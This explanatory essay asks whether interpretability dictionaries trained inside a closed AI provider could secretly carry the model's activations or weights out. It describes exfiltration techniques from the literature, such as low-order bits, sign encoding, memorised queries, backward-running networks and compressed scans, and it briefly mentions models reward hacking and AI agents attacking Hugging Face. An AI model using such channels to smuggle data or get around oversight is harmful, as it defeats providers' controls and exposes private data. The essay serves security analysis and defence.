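# Learned sparse dictionaries as a covert channel for a closed model's activations and weights

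## Training an interpretability dictionary on a model whose internals are secret

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, a small network trained on a language model's internal signals to break them into parts a person can recognise. Training one requires access to those signals, and the companies that hold the strongest models (providers) keep both the signals and the models secret. As a compromise, a provider could let an outside researcher train the dictionary on the provider's computers and take home only the trained numbers. But a dictionary can contain billions of numbers, and a researcher who controls the training could encode the provider's secrets in some of them.

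### Activations, dictionaries and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation. Activations change with the input, whereas the model's weights, the numbers that define the computation, stay fixed once the provider has finished training, and anyone who obtains the weights has a copy of the model.

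Activations take up a lot of storage. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes running 3 billion tokens through the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking and saving the activations from a single layer. After compression, they filled about 33 terabytes, or about 11 kilobytes per token.

Dictionaries rest on a hypothesis about these lists, namely that each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock, and that many of the directions correspond to something a human would recognise. A dictionary has m units called latents, usually many more than d. Latent i has an encoder vector uᵢ and a decoder vector vᵢ, both of length d. Given an activation x, the encoder scores every latent:

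aᵢ = uᵢ · x + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a learned offset. A sparsity rule then sets nearly all the scores to zero and leaves the few survivors as z. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the survivors' decoder vectors, each weighted by its score, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

Training adjusts all these numbers, over many activations, to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small.

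The sparsity rule comes in several versions. Early dictionaries kept every positive score and were trained with a penalty in the loss, λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|), which pushes scores towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest scores, a rule known as TopK. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, mostly used JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and λ is added to the loss for every active latent. Their dictionaries, which Google released for its open Gemma 3 models, have between about 16,000 and a million latents and are trained to have between 10 and 150 of them active on a typical token.

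Even a very large dictionary with nothing deliberately hidden in it reconstructs a model's activations with substantial loss. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a model sublayer's output from that sublayer's input.

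A probe is much simpler. It reads one property from an activation h, usually by a weighted sum w · h + b, which a logistic function turns into a probability p. The researcher supplies examples labelled y = 1 where the property is present and y = 0 where it is absent, and training minimises the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. The probes in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) have this form and detect whether an AI agent has just read text containing planted hostile instructions. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to catch models that cheat to earn a reward instead of doing the task.

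A probe can find only what its maker thought to label. *Position* (2025) argues for sparse autoencoders because they can discover concepts that nobody had specified beforehand. However, a dictionary is larger than a probe, with more than 2md numbers compared with d + 1.

### Why outsiders want access and providers hold back

A dictionary fits one layer of one model, so outsiders can't use one from an open model to learn what a closed model represents, and providers mostly keep their own dictionaries private. OpenAI let outsiders browse the features of its GPT-4 dictionary in a viewer, but the dictionaries it released for download were for GPT-2 small, an old model whose weights were already public. Outsiders are left mostly with text, which supports only limited and noisy evaluation, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Interpretability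 often needs the internal states as well.

Access to a model's activations can help with safety work. Google DeepMind (2025) says its dictionaries can be used to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and gaps between the reasoning a model writes down and its internal state. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators who can see activations test a model more effectively than those who can only query it, and so miss fewer dangerous capabilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including model internals, but grant that many of the details are legitimately confidential.

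The research value of dictionaries may not justify the security risk to a provider. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team that trained this large suite of dictionaries reported that it had deprioritised fundamental research on the method. Probes have a better recent record as working detectors, and they are far smaller.

A provider has an obvious reason to guard its model's weights and two less obvious reasons to guard its activations.

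One reason to keep activations secret is that they help an outsider reconstruct the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary paid access to recover a whole layer of weights from two OpenAI models for under $20. That layer turns the final activation into scores for the next token. They also learned the length, d, of each model's activation vectors (1,024 and 2,048), which OpenAI had not published. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) makes this kind of reverse engineering easier, and could in the extreme expose the weights themselves. Returning a dictionary to an outsider discloses d without any attack, since every vector in it has that length.

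The other reason is that activations contain the text that produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations in standard language models. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, taking about 28 seconds per prompt. This result has limited relevance here because the algorithm tests candidate tokens by running the model on them, so a thief who had only the activations could not use it. Researchers who train a dictionary will also often have chosen the text themselves, in which case the activations reveal only how the model represents it. The privacy problem becomes serious if the provider supplies its customers' conversations as training data.

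### What crosses the boundary

Charnock and colleagues point to two established ways of lowering these risks. The researcher can use an interface that leaves the weights on the provider's servers, or work on the provider's premises, as the outside assessors do in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Both arrangements keep the model with the provider, but neither determines what the researcher may take away.

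The arrangement in question goes like this:

1. The provider runs the closed model on its secured computers and gives the researcher's program a place to run beside it. Nothing leaves these computers without the provider's permission; their limit is the boundary.
2. The program feeds text through the model and reads the activation at a chosen layer for each token.
3. It trains a dictionary or a probe on those activations, which stay inside.
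4. The researcher asks for a file of trained numbers, the returned parameters.
5. The provider lets that file out, and nothing else.

The dictionary file is supposed to hold general directions and no raw data, which makes it look safe. Whether it actually excludes raw data depends on who controlled the earlier steps, and the researcher may control up to three things.

Control of the code is the most powerful channel, because the program writes every number in the file, and those numbers need not all be learned from the training objective. Control of the data is weaker, but the choice of text still influences the numbers even when the provider has fixed the program. The researcher can also convey information by choosing what to return. A researcher who trains 1,024 equally good dictionaries and takes one home can convey 10 bits by that choice alone, even if the provider has inspected every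 line of code and every document.

Providers worry that a dishonest researcher will try to recover activations or weights from the returned parameters once the file is outside. The researcher's program has access to activations because it trains on them, but it can reach the weights only if the provider's set-up lets outside code read the model's memory or files. The provider knows its own model, sees the file before release, can test how well it works as a dictionary, and may have read the code. It does not know whether the researcher has a private rule for turning the parameters back into secrets, or what that rule would be. Even if the researcher is honest, somebody who had tampered with the researcher's software could decode the dictionary once it was made public.

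Nobody appears to have published a test of this leak on a sparse autoencoder, and the relevant experiments used other kinds of trained model. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) examines a different threat, in which a tampered dictionary harms whoever installs it.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, meaning a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be certain that it cannot pass the data back to the program's owner. Here the model provider is the customer, the training code is the service, and the researcher is the owner. Lampson noted that the customer can tell from the output if the program does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Similarly, basic tests will reveal a dictionary that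 reconstructs activations poorly, but one that reconstructs them well may still be leaking.

In one of Lampson's examples, which closely fits this case, a service has to send its owner a bill, and the bill can encode the customer's data. Restricting the bill's form cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and reserved the term "covert channel" for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the computer's load.

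By that strict usage, the returned parameters are a legitimate channel too. Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists now speak of information hiding when two parties may communicate on permitted subjects and one of them hides forbidden content in a permitted message. The standard example is a picture that encodes text in its faintest colour differences. Information hiding is the closer technical match for the returned parameters, but they also fit the looser and more common sense of covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. The file is meant to convey a working dictionary, and nobody intends the exact values of its numbers as a message. Millen also records that when a workshop raised the question of whether any malicious party had really tried to exploit covert channels, Bob Morris answered "Yes"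 and gave no details.

Secrets could get into the file in two ways. Someone could deliberately put information there (a payload), or ordinary training might leave recognisable traces of particular activations (accidental retention), for instance if one latent came to activate only on a single rare input. A provider can prevent most payloads by writing and running the training program itself, but this does not reduce accidental retention.

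The running example here is a dictionary that reads activations of d = 8,192 numbers and has m = 131,072 latents, sixteen for every number in the activation. Gao and colleagues used the same number of latents in some of their tests on GPT-2 small, and it is well within the range of the Gemma dictionaries. The encoder vectors contain 8,192 × 131,072, or about 1.07 billion, numbers, and the decoder vectors contain the same number. Offsets and thresholds add roughly a hundredth of one per cent. The total is about 2.15 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each make a file of 4.3 gigabytes. A linear probe on the same model would take 16 kilobytes, about as much as one uncompressed activation. Lampson's customer could limit the bill to tens of bits, whereas this file contains 34 billion bits, though a payload could not use all of them without replacing the dictionary entirely.

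A provider could respond in four ways. It could keep the trained dictionary inside the boundary and let researchers work on it there, so that no file leaves. It could release the dictionary but limit its size, much as Lampson suggested bounding a channel's capacity where closing it is impractical. It could fix the training recipe (the code, data, settings and random seed) and run the training itself, so that the researcher cannot choose individual parameter values. Or it could check the finished parameters and alter them slightly before release, in the hope of destroying any hidden payload while keeping the dictionary usable.

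## Experiments in which exported models carried their training data out

All four responses assume that a model can do its official job and carry secrets out at the same time. Researchers have demonstrated this several times since 2017, with text classifiers, face classifiers and networks that outline organs in medical scans. In each case the secret was the model's training data, which for a dictionary would be the closed model's activations.

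### Untrusted code on a sealed machine

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a company that has private data but little expertise. The company runs a supplier's training code on its own data, then publishes the model or lets people query it. The supplier never sees the data and cannot communicate with the code while it runs. Before release, the company checks that the model is accurate on examples held back from training. Such arrangements already existed. The algorithm marketplace Algorithmia, for example, told customers worried about leaks to use only programs without internet access.

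The company corresponds to the model provider in the dictionary case, and the supplier corresponds to the outside researcher. In both cases, only trained parameters get out.

Song and colleagues put data in the low-order bits of each parameter (the binary equivalent of its last decimal places), in the parameters' values, in their signs, and in the model's learned answers to artificial examples.

The low-order bits of a model's parameters held the most training data. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics had 2.6 million parameters of 32 bits each, and 22 bits of each parameter could be overwritten without hurting accuracy. That left room for 57 million bits of compressed text, equivalent to 70% of a training set of about 10,000 documents, and all of the text was recovered intact. In image classifiers, 18 to 22 bits per parameter could be overwritten. Data stored this way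 is also the easiest to destroy, because random noise written to the same bits erases it.

Parameter values and signs stored less data. When the values tracked pixel brightness, a classifier that guessed a person's gender from a photograph could hold about 200 small grey-scale faces, with an average error of 15 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Signs carry only one bit per parameter, so the same network held 25 faces that way, but the copies were nearly perfect and accuracy did not suffer. A harder official task leaves less room for hidden data. A similar network that had to tell 530 people apart, instead of two genders, lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy when its signs carried faces.

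With the fourth method, the supplier can recover the secret without the model file. The training data includes artificial inputs whose labels encode the secret, and the model memorises them while it learns its real task. Anyone who later submits the same inputs can read the secret from the model's answers. The training algorithm is unchanged, so using a standard algorithm does not by itself prevent the leak. This method recovered 17 recognisable faces from the gender classifier. Each query revealed only one bit, and a face had 2,500 pixels at 4 bits per pixel, so recovering one face took 10,000 queries. The training set needed 170,000 artificial inputs, three times the number of real photographs.

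Later work has extended this method. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes how to systematically recover complete training samples by querying deployed models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) applies the same general idea to language models that companies fine-tune on private text.

Deliberate leaks like these can be much larger than accidental ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared ten methods for reconstructing training data from models not rigged to leak. Some of the methods need extra information, such as gradients or two successive versions of the model, and critics of one well-known family argue that it recovers only a typical example of each class. Someone who controls the training code, by contrast, can choose which documents or faces to take. Song and colleagues compared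 this difference to the one between a side channel, where information escapes by accident, and a covert channel.

The models were tiny by current standards, with between 300,000 and 2.6 million parameters, and public datasets stood in for private ones. Neither limitation should reassure a provider much, because a larger file has more room to carry training data.

### A network that also runs backwards

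Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023), in *Transpose Attack*, trained networks that classify images when run forwards and use the same weights to produce a stored image from its index number when run backwards. An inspector who only runs the network forwards sees an ordinary classifier. The setting is a service that lets people train models on confidential data and releases only those that perform reasonably well.

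A small three-layer network returned all 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Photographs were harder to recover. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, returned at least 5,000 recognisable images, and a larger network returned about 21,200 portraits of about 800 celebrities. Image quality fell as the number of stored images rose.

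The digits take up about 47 megabytes uncompressed, several times the size of the network that stored them. They fit within the format limit (the number of parameters times the bits stored for each) because the network needs to store what handwritten digits have in common only once, and because the copies are approximate. A new classifier of facial attributes scored almost as well when trained on 21,000 stolen portraits (64.3%) as on the originals (65.6%). With about 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the gap was much wider, 61% for the copies and 79% for the originals.

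Amit and colleagues also varied the network's shape. Widening layers generally improved storage more than adding more layers did, and the total number of parameters was a poor predictor of how much a network could store.

The attack doesn't work in every case. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to store 100 chest X-rays in a diagnostic classifier, but this made the classifier's diagnoses no better than guesswork. A hospital that tested the model would have refused to release it.

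### Scans leaving hospital data lakes

Hospitals increasingly pool their scans in data lakes. These are a kind of trusted research environment, a secured facility where researchers analyse confidential data and may export only approved results. A researcher can train a model there and ask to export it. Since 2022 a group at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, has been testing what other data an exported model could carry.

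Li, Ayache and Delingette (2022), in *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images*, combined a network that outlines the liver in CT scans with a learned image compressor. The exported file contained the outlining network, the decompressor and the compressed scans. With ordinary zip compression, a file carrying 100 CT scans would have come to 13.5 gigabytes, which any hospital would notice. With learned compression it was 828 megabytes, of which the decompressor alone took up 598. The stolen scans were nearly as useful as the originals: a liver-outlining network scored 0.926 after training on the copies and 0.928 after training on the real scans. (The measure, called Dice, is the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, from 0 to 1.)

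In their fuller paper, *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) cut a 627-megabyte version of the decompressor to 29 megabytes and found that image quality improved. At least a hundred scans then fitted into an exported model of about 300 megabytes. The copies were hard to tell from the originals, and the model still performed its official task well.

In the 300-megabyte models, the compressed scans were stored as extra entries in the file, outside the parameters. A provider can block this method by accepting only the arrays that a dictionary requires. To store the scans inside the parameters, Li and colleagues needed the large decompressor as a carrier. They could use 16 of the 32 bits in each of its parameters before its images began to show flaws.

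The newest attack does not need extra entries. Thellier's group, which includes the same researchers, fitted up to 99 brain scans of 153 slices each into a 30-megabyte model. At that extreme, nearly all of the model's 7.8 million parameters carried part of an image code, yet its ability to outline tumours remained stable. The reconstructions are approximate. They show recognisable anatomy, but the group did not test whether anyone could identify a patient or make a diagnosis from them. The attack also requires the thief to have already trained an image generator on similar scans outside the hospital. The generator supplies the features that brains have in common, so the model file needs to carry only what is particular to each slice. Quality may fall if the hospital's scans look different from those the generator was trained on.

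The payloads usually reduced performance on the official task only slightly. The scores below are percentages, except for Dice. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and random guessing would score 50.

| Experiment | Exported model | What came out | Honest model's score | Score with payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, low-order bits | Newsgroup classifier, 2.6 million parameters | 70% of the training documents, exact | 80.58 (accuracy) | 80.60 |
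| Song and colleagues, one-bit answers | Gender classifier, 460,000 parameters | 17 faces, approximate | 97.44 (accuracy) | 96.94 |
| Attack of Amit and colleagues, rerun by Thellier and colleagues | X-ray classifier, 30 megabytes | 100 chest X-rays, approximate | 75.9 (AUC) | 48.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Liver-outlining network, 828 megabytes | 100 CT scans, close copies | 0.93 (Dice) | 0.87 |
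| Thellier and colleagues | Tumour-outlining network, 30 megabytes | 1,641 slices of brain scans, approximate | 0.77 (Dice) | 0.74 |

A hospital would see only the last column. A Dice score of 0.74 looks like the work of a slightly less skilled researcher, so nobody would have reason to suspect theft without an honestly trained model to compare it with.

### Why the files had room to spare

These attacks work because a model needs far less precision and capacity for its task than its file provides.

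Song and colleagues removed most of the precision from the newsgroup classifier's parameters by overwriting 22 bits of each one, and the classifier sorted posts as well as before. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size) and 23 for the digits (*GrayShield*, 2026). The overwriting left the sign, the exponent and one bit of the digits, so a parameter could change by as much as half its value.

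Spare capacity is harder to see than spare precision in the stored parameters, because it depends on what the network could learn. Song and colleagues trained networks that differed in the width of one layer. The narrow networks did the official task about as well as the wide ones but were much worse at memorising artificial examples. The extra parameters in the wide networks contributed little to the official task and could hold a payload.

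Song and colleagues wanted training methods under which a model captures only what its task requires. They left open how to build or certify such methods.

### What carries over to a dictionary

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, but two studies of sparse autoencoders are closely related. Ahlers and colleagues gave an attacker full access to a dictionary and its training procedure, and had the attacker optimise the dictionary for a hidden second purpose, changing the behaviour of any model into which someone inserts it. This is evidence that a dictionary can serve two purposes, but the attack does not extract secret information. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* examines whether a dictionary's reconstructions preserve evidence that a particular document was used to fine-tune the underlying model. That evidence is weaker in the reconstructions, and much of it remains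 in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This result applies to activations passed through a dictionary, not to the dictionary's own parameters.

The case for dictionaries therefore rests on analogy, parts of which are strong. The running example has 2.15 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as the newsgroup classifier. Real dictionaries can be larger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained one with 2.1 million latents, sixteen times as many as the example, on the base model of GPT-4o.

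The example dictionary has less spare precision per parameter than the early classifiers had, because it stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. One common 16-bit format is the top half of a 32-bit number, so saving a dictionary in that format discards the low-order bits where a payload is easiest to put. The classifiers in Song's low-order-bit experiments needed between 10 and 14 bits of each parameter. If a dictionary needs the same number, between two and six of its 16 bits are spare. Nobody has measured this, and a dictionary's task could well need more precision than classifying newsgroup posts.

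The task also doesn't determine the parameters. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data and model may produce different concepts. Even if a provider has an honest dictionary of its own, it can't expect the researcher's to match, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the researcher's is dishonest.

A dictionary is in one respect a better carrier than a classifier. Amit and colleagues assumed that a thief could not export an autoencoder where the host expected a classifier, because a network built to reproduce its inputs would arouse suspicion. A sparse autoencoder is that kind of network, and an outside researcher who asks for one has permission to receive it. It is also a lossy compressor for activations. The newest hospital attack needed an image generator trained elsewhere on similar scans. No outsider could train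 the equivalent for a closed model, because its activations have their own form, but a dictionary learns that form inside the provider's boundary, and the file that the provider releases includes the decoder.

### What is different about a dictionary

A classifier has to get only the label right, so its parameters can change a good deal before any answer does. A dictionary has to reproduce all d numbers of an activation, and the squared error registers every deviation. That sounds like a much stricter test, but small changes have very small effects. Suppose a payload shifts each decoder vector in a random direction by a fraction ε of its length. If the active decoder vectors point in largely unrelated directions, the shifts mostly fail to line up, and

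added squared error ≈ ε² ‖x̂ − c‖²

where x̂ − c is the reconstruction without its constant part. A shift of 1% adds an error of about 0.01% of the reconstruction's squared length, and even a shift of 10% adds only about 1%. Changes to the encoder could do more damage, because they can alter which latents survive the sparsity rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that developers often check reconstruction on activations held back from training. This check would catch a crude payload. It would probably miss a shift of 1%, since honest dictionaries already have substantial reconstruction error.

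The usual sparsity penalty leaves room for hidden data because it applies to the latents' activations, not to the numbers in the file. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this penalty as a competition in which a latent's contribution to the reconstruction has to justify its magnitude. Activating without improving the reconstruction therefore increases the loss. But a latent that never activates adds nothing to the penalty, whatever its vectors contain. The TopK rule has no such penalty.

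Sparsity also makes testing harder. Only 64 of the 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary are active on any token, so the average latent is active about once in 33,000 tokens. A test on 10,000 tokens would activate at most 640,000 latents, less than a third of them. But a provider can fix this with little compute by running the dictionary over many millions of tokens and deleting any latent that never fires.

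Requiring decoder vectors to have unit length restricts a payload very little. Developers often rescale each decoder vector to length 1, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the rescaled vectors as the dictionary. Fixing a vector's length removes one of its 8,192 degrees of freedom, or about 0.01%. The order of the latents is also arbitrary, so it could carry information without affecting the reconstruction. For 131,072 latents, the order can encode about 2 million bits, enough for fewer than 16 uncompressed activations. The provider can remove this information by sorting the latents according to its own rule.

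The biggest difference is the amount of data to be stolen. Seventy per cent of the newsgroup posts fitted into a small classifier because the whole collection was small. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking overnight, and at 33 terabytes they would fill the running example's file more than 7,000 times. No single dictionary could hold a meaningful share of a large model's activations from one night. A thief would have to choose which ones to take, and the selection would be worth less than a similar selection of scans, because one stolen scan can harm a patient but one stolen activation harms almost nobody unless it came from a customer's conversation.

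Weights are more valuable to steal, but they are too big for one file. A trillion weights stored at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, more than a hundred times the size of the example. The nearest precedent is *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020), which describes hiding a working network in another network's parameters and mentions industrial espionage as a possible use. According to Amit and colleagues, the hidden network in that work trains alongside its carrier and shares the carrier's weights. A closed model's weights, however, exist before the dictionary does, so a thief whose code could read them would have to copy them as they are.

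A dataset too large for one export can be split across several. Amit and colleagues estimated that an attacker who wanted high-quality copies could extract all of CIFAR-10 in 25 exports and a collection of 160,000 celebrity portraits in 10. Since a dictionary fits only one layer, a researcher studying a model with 60 layers has a legitimate reason to request 60 files. At 4.3 gigabytes each, they total 258 gigabytes, about half the size of those trillion weights. However, a payload that filled the files completely would leave no working dictionaries for the provider to approve.

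## The case for keeping trained dictionaries inside

A provider can rule out this kind of leak by never releasing the trained dictionary. If it releases no numbers trained on the model's activations, outsiders can't extract a payload from them, or the traces that honest training may leave by accident.

Keeping trained dictionaries inside is the only one of the four responses that works without any knowledge of how a thief might hide a payload. Attacks on exported models have improved a great deal since 2017, so a provider that releases files has to worry about future methods too. The provider can switch off a dictionary on its own computers as soon as it suspects a problem, but it can't take back an exported file, which a thief can study for years.

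Withholding a trained dictionary limits outside researchers less than one might expect, because a dictionary has very little use without its model. To find out what a latent represents, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it most strongly, then perhaps changes its activation and observes how the model's behaviour shifts. Both steps require running the closed model. A researcher can't apply an exported dictionary without the model's activations, and a provider that releases those activations protects very little by withholding the dictionary. With the file alone, a researcher can study the dictionary's geometry, such as which decoder vectors point in similar directions, but can't test what any latent responds to.

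### Working with a dictionary that stays put

The access this work needs depends on the experiment. In their January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, including activations. White-box access lets the evaluator read and change internal states and see gradients. Training a dictionary and recording which latents respond to a text requires only reading activations, so it arguably counts as grey-box work, while changing a latent's score and running the rest of the model is white-box work.

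Charnock and colleagues rate white-box access as the greatest security risk. They suggest it for models that are a large step beyond their predecessors, for evaluations that a deployment decision depends on, and for cases where privacy-preserving tools can support it. They propose two ways to reduce the risk, an interface run by the provider and work on the provider's premises. Both suit a dictionary that never leaves the provider.

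The interface would have to restrict what it returns, because outsiders could save any raw activations it gave them. The researcher would send in text or code and receive a short answer, such as which latents were active. On the premises, the provider can borrow controls that other industries already use. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an outsider opens, escorts, and a ban on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. They also mention secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer where code can run on data without exposing it. These tools probably need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

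### What health-data facilities do with trained models

Trusted research environments faced this choice before AI companies did. There, a staff member called an output checker usually reads each table or graph before it leaves. That procedure fails for trained models because nobody can read them. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 14 such facilities in the UK and six elsewhere. None had a mature process for releasing trained models. They relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate, and the paper warns that a checker's failure to see anything sensitive in a model is no evidence that the model is safe.

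In their view, the serious difficulty was getting a model out of a facility, not training it inside. A facility that can't check a model has good reason to allow the training and refuse the export. In medicine, a ban on export makes most of the work pointless, because a model that detects tumours has to leave the facility before any hospital can use it on patients. A dictionary is useful mainly where the closed model is, so keeping it inside sacrifices much less.

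### Assessors on site at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun to let outside assessors work on their premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first such assessment took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

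On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Its protocols include a secure on-site environment, cooling-off periods for assessors and a disclosure period before publication.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes the conditions of Transluce's access. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, working on OpenAI-supplied devices, and may run some of their own tools on the models. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

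Goodfire's assignment is the closest to dictionary research. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, and will publish findings as they work. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

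Neither Transluce's terms nor OpenAI's description of Goodfire's work mentions whether assessors may take away parameters they have trained. The redaction terms suggest that they couldn't do so freely, since OpenAI could easily class a dictionary of its model as non-public information. There is now some precedent for running an outsider's tools beside a closed model, but these documents don't settle whether the trained dictionaries must stay inside.

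### What research loses

Other scientists can't check a dictionary without access to it. Training a new one doesn't solve this, because it may not learn the same concepts. If a paper reports that latent 40,112 responds to deception, they need the original file to test that claim.

Hosting the dictionary would partly fix this. The provider could let outsiders submit text and see which latents activate, which would go further than OpenAI's viewer for its GPT-4 dictionary. Sceptics could then test latent 40,112 on examples that the original team never considered, though they would have to trust that the answers came from the dictionary in the paper. To support that trust, the provider could publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a fingerprint of a few hundred bits, when the researchers finish their work. An auditor on site could later confirm that the hosted file matches it. Zero-knowledge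 proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, might eventually verify individual answers too, but Charnock and colleagues consider them too inefficient for use at scale.

Hosting lasts only as long as the provider allows. Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI and Transluce has six weeks. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it. For a dictionary, this would mean keeping an old model running for years. That would be expensive for a model with a trillion parameters, though storing the dictionary file would cost almost nothing. The provider could instead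 record every latent's response to a large, fixed collection of texts before retiring the model. Outsiders could still search those records, but they could no longer try their own texts.

A provider may also want to end access when the findings are embarrassing. Transluce has a modest protection against this because it will publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, but reporting a refusal would not reverse it.

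The third drawback is that very few people get access. Anyone can download the dictionaries that Google released for its open models, whereas OpenAI chose four organisations. Even those four may see less than they need. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Dictionary researchers need to run experiments more than they need to read staff messages, but working on site doesn't guarantee that they can. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging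 Face, they could not query the model involved.

If outsiders can't repeat an experiment, someone with inside knowledge can vouch for it. OpenAI once attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Apollo Research has a more formal arrangement, which Mowshowitz also quotes. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark every conclusion that rested on non-public evidence. With these practices, readers know whom they are trusting, but a second experiment would be a better check. Another team could train its own dictionary inside the company and see whether it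 reaches the same conclusion about the model.

Publication rights protect an assessor's conclusions better than the evidence behind them. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the project. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer's right to redact be narrow and that evaluators state whether any redaction affects the report's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing summaries or redacted versions and giving the full report to the company's board. In dictionary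 research, the evidence includes the dictionary itself, so even a generous publication agreement would leave most readers with only the conclusion and a few examples.

How much research suffers when a dictionary stays inside the provider depends on what the research is for. An assessor who wants to know whether a particular model deceives its users needs an answer that the provider, its board or a regulator can act on, and can get one by using the dictionary inside. A scientist who wants to improve dictionaries needs other people to build on the result, but can do much of that work on open models. The restriction mainly hurts researchers who study how the strongest closed models differ from open ones, because they can't answer that question using open models alone and outside experts can't check answers produced inside.

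### Answers, figures and notes

Keeping the trained dictionary inside greatly reduces how much can leak, but some information still gets out because the researcher has to learn something from the work.

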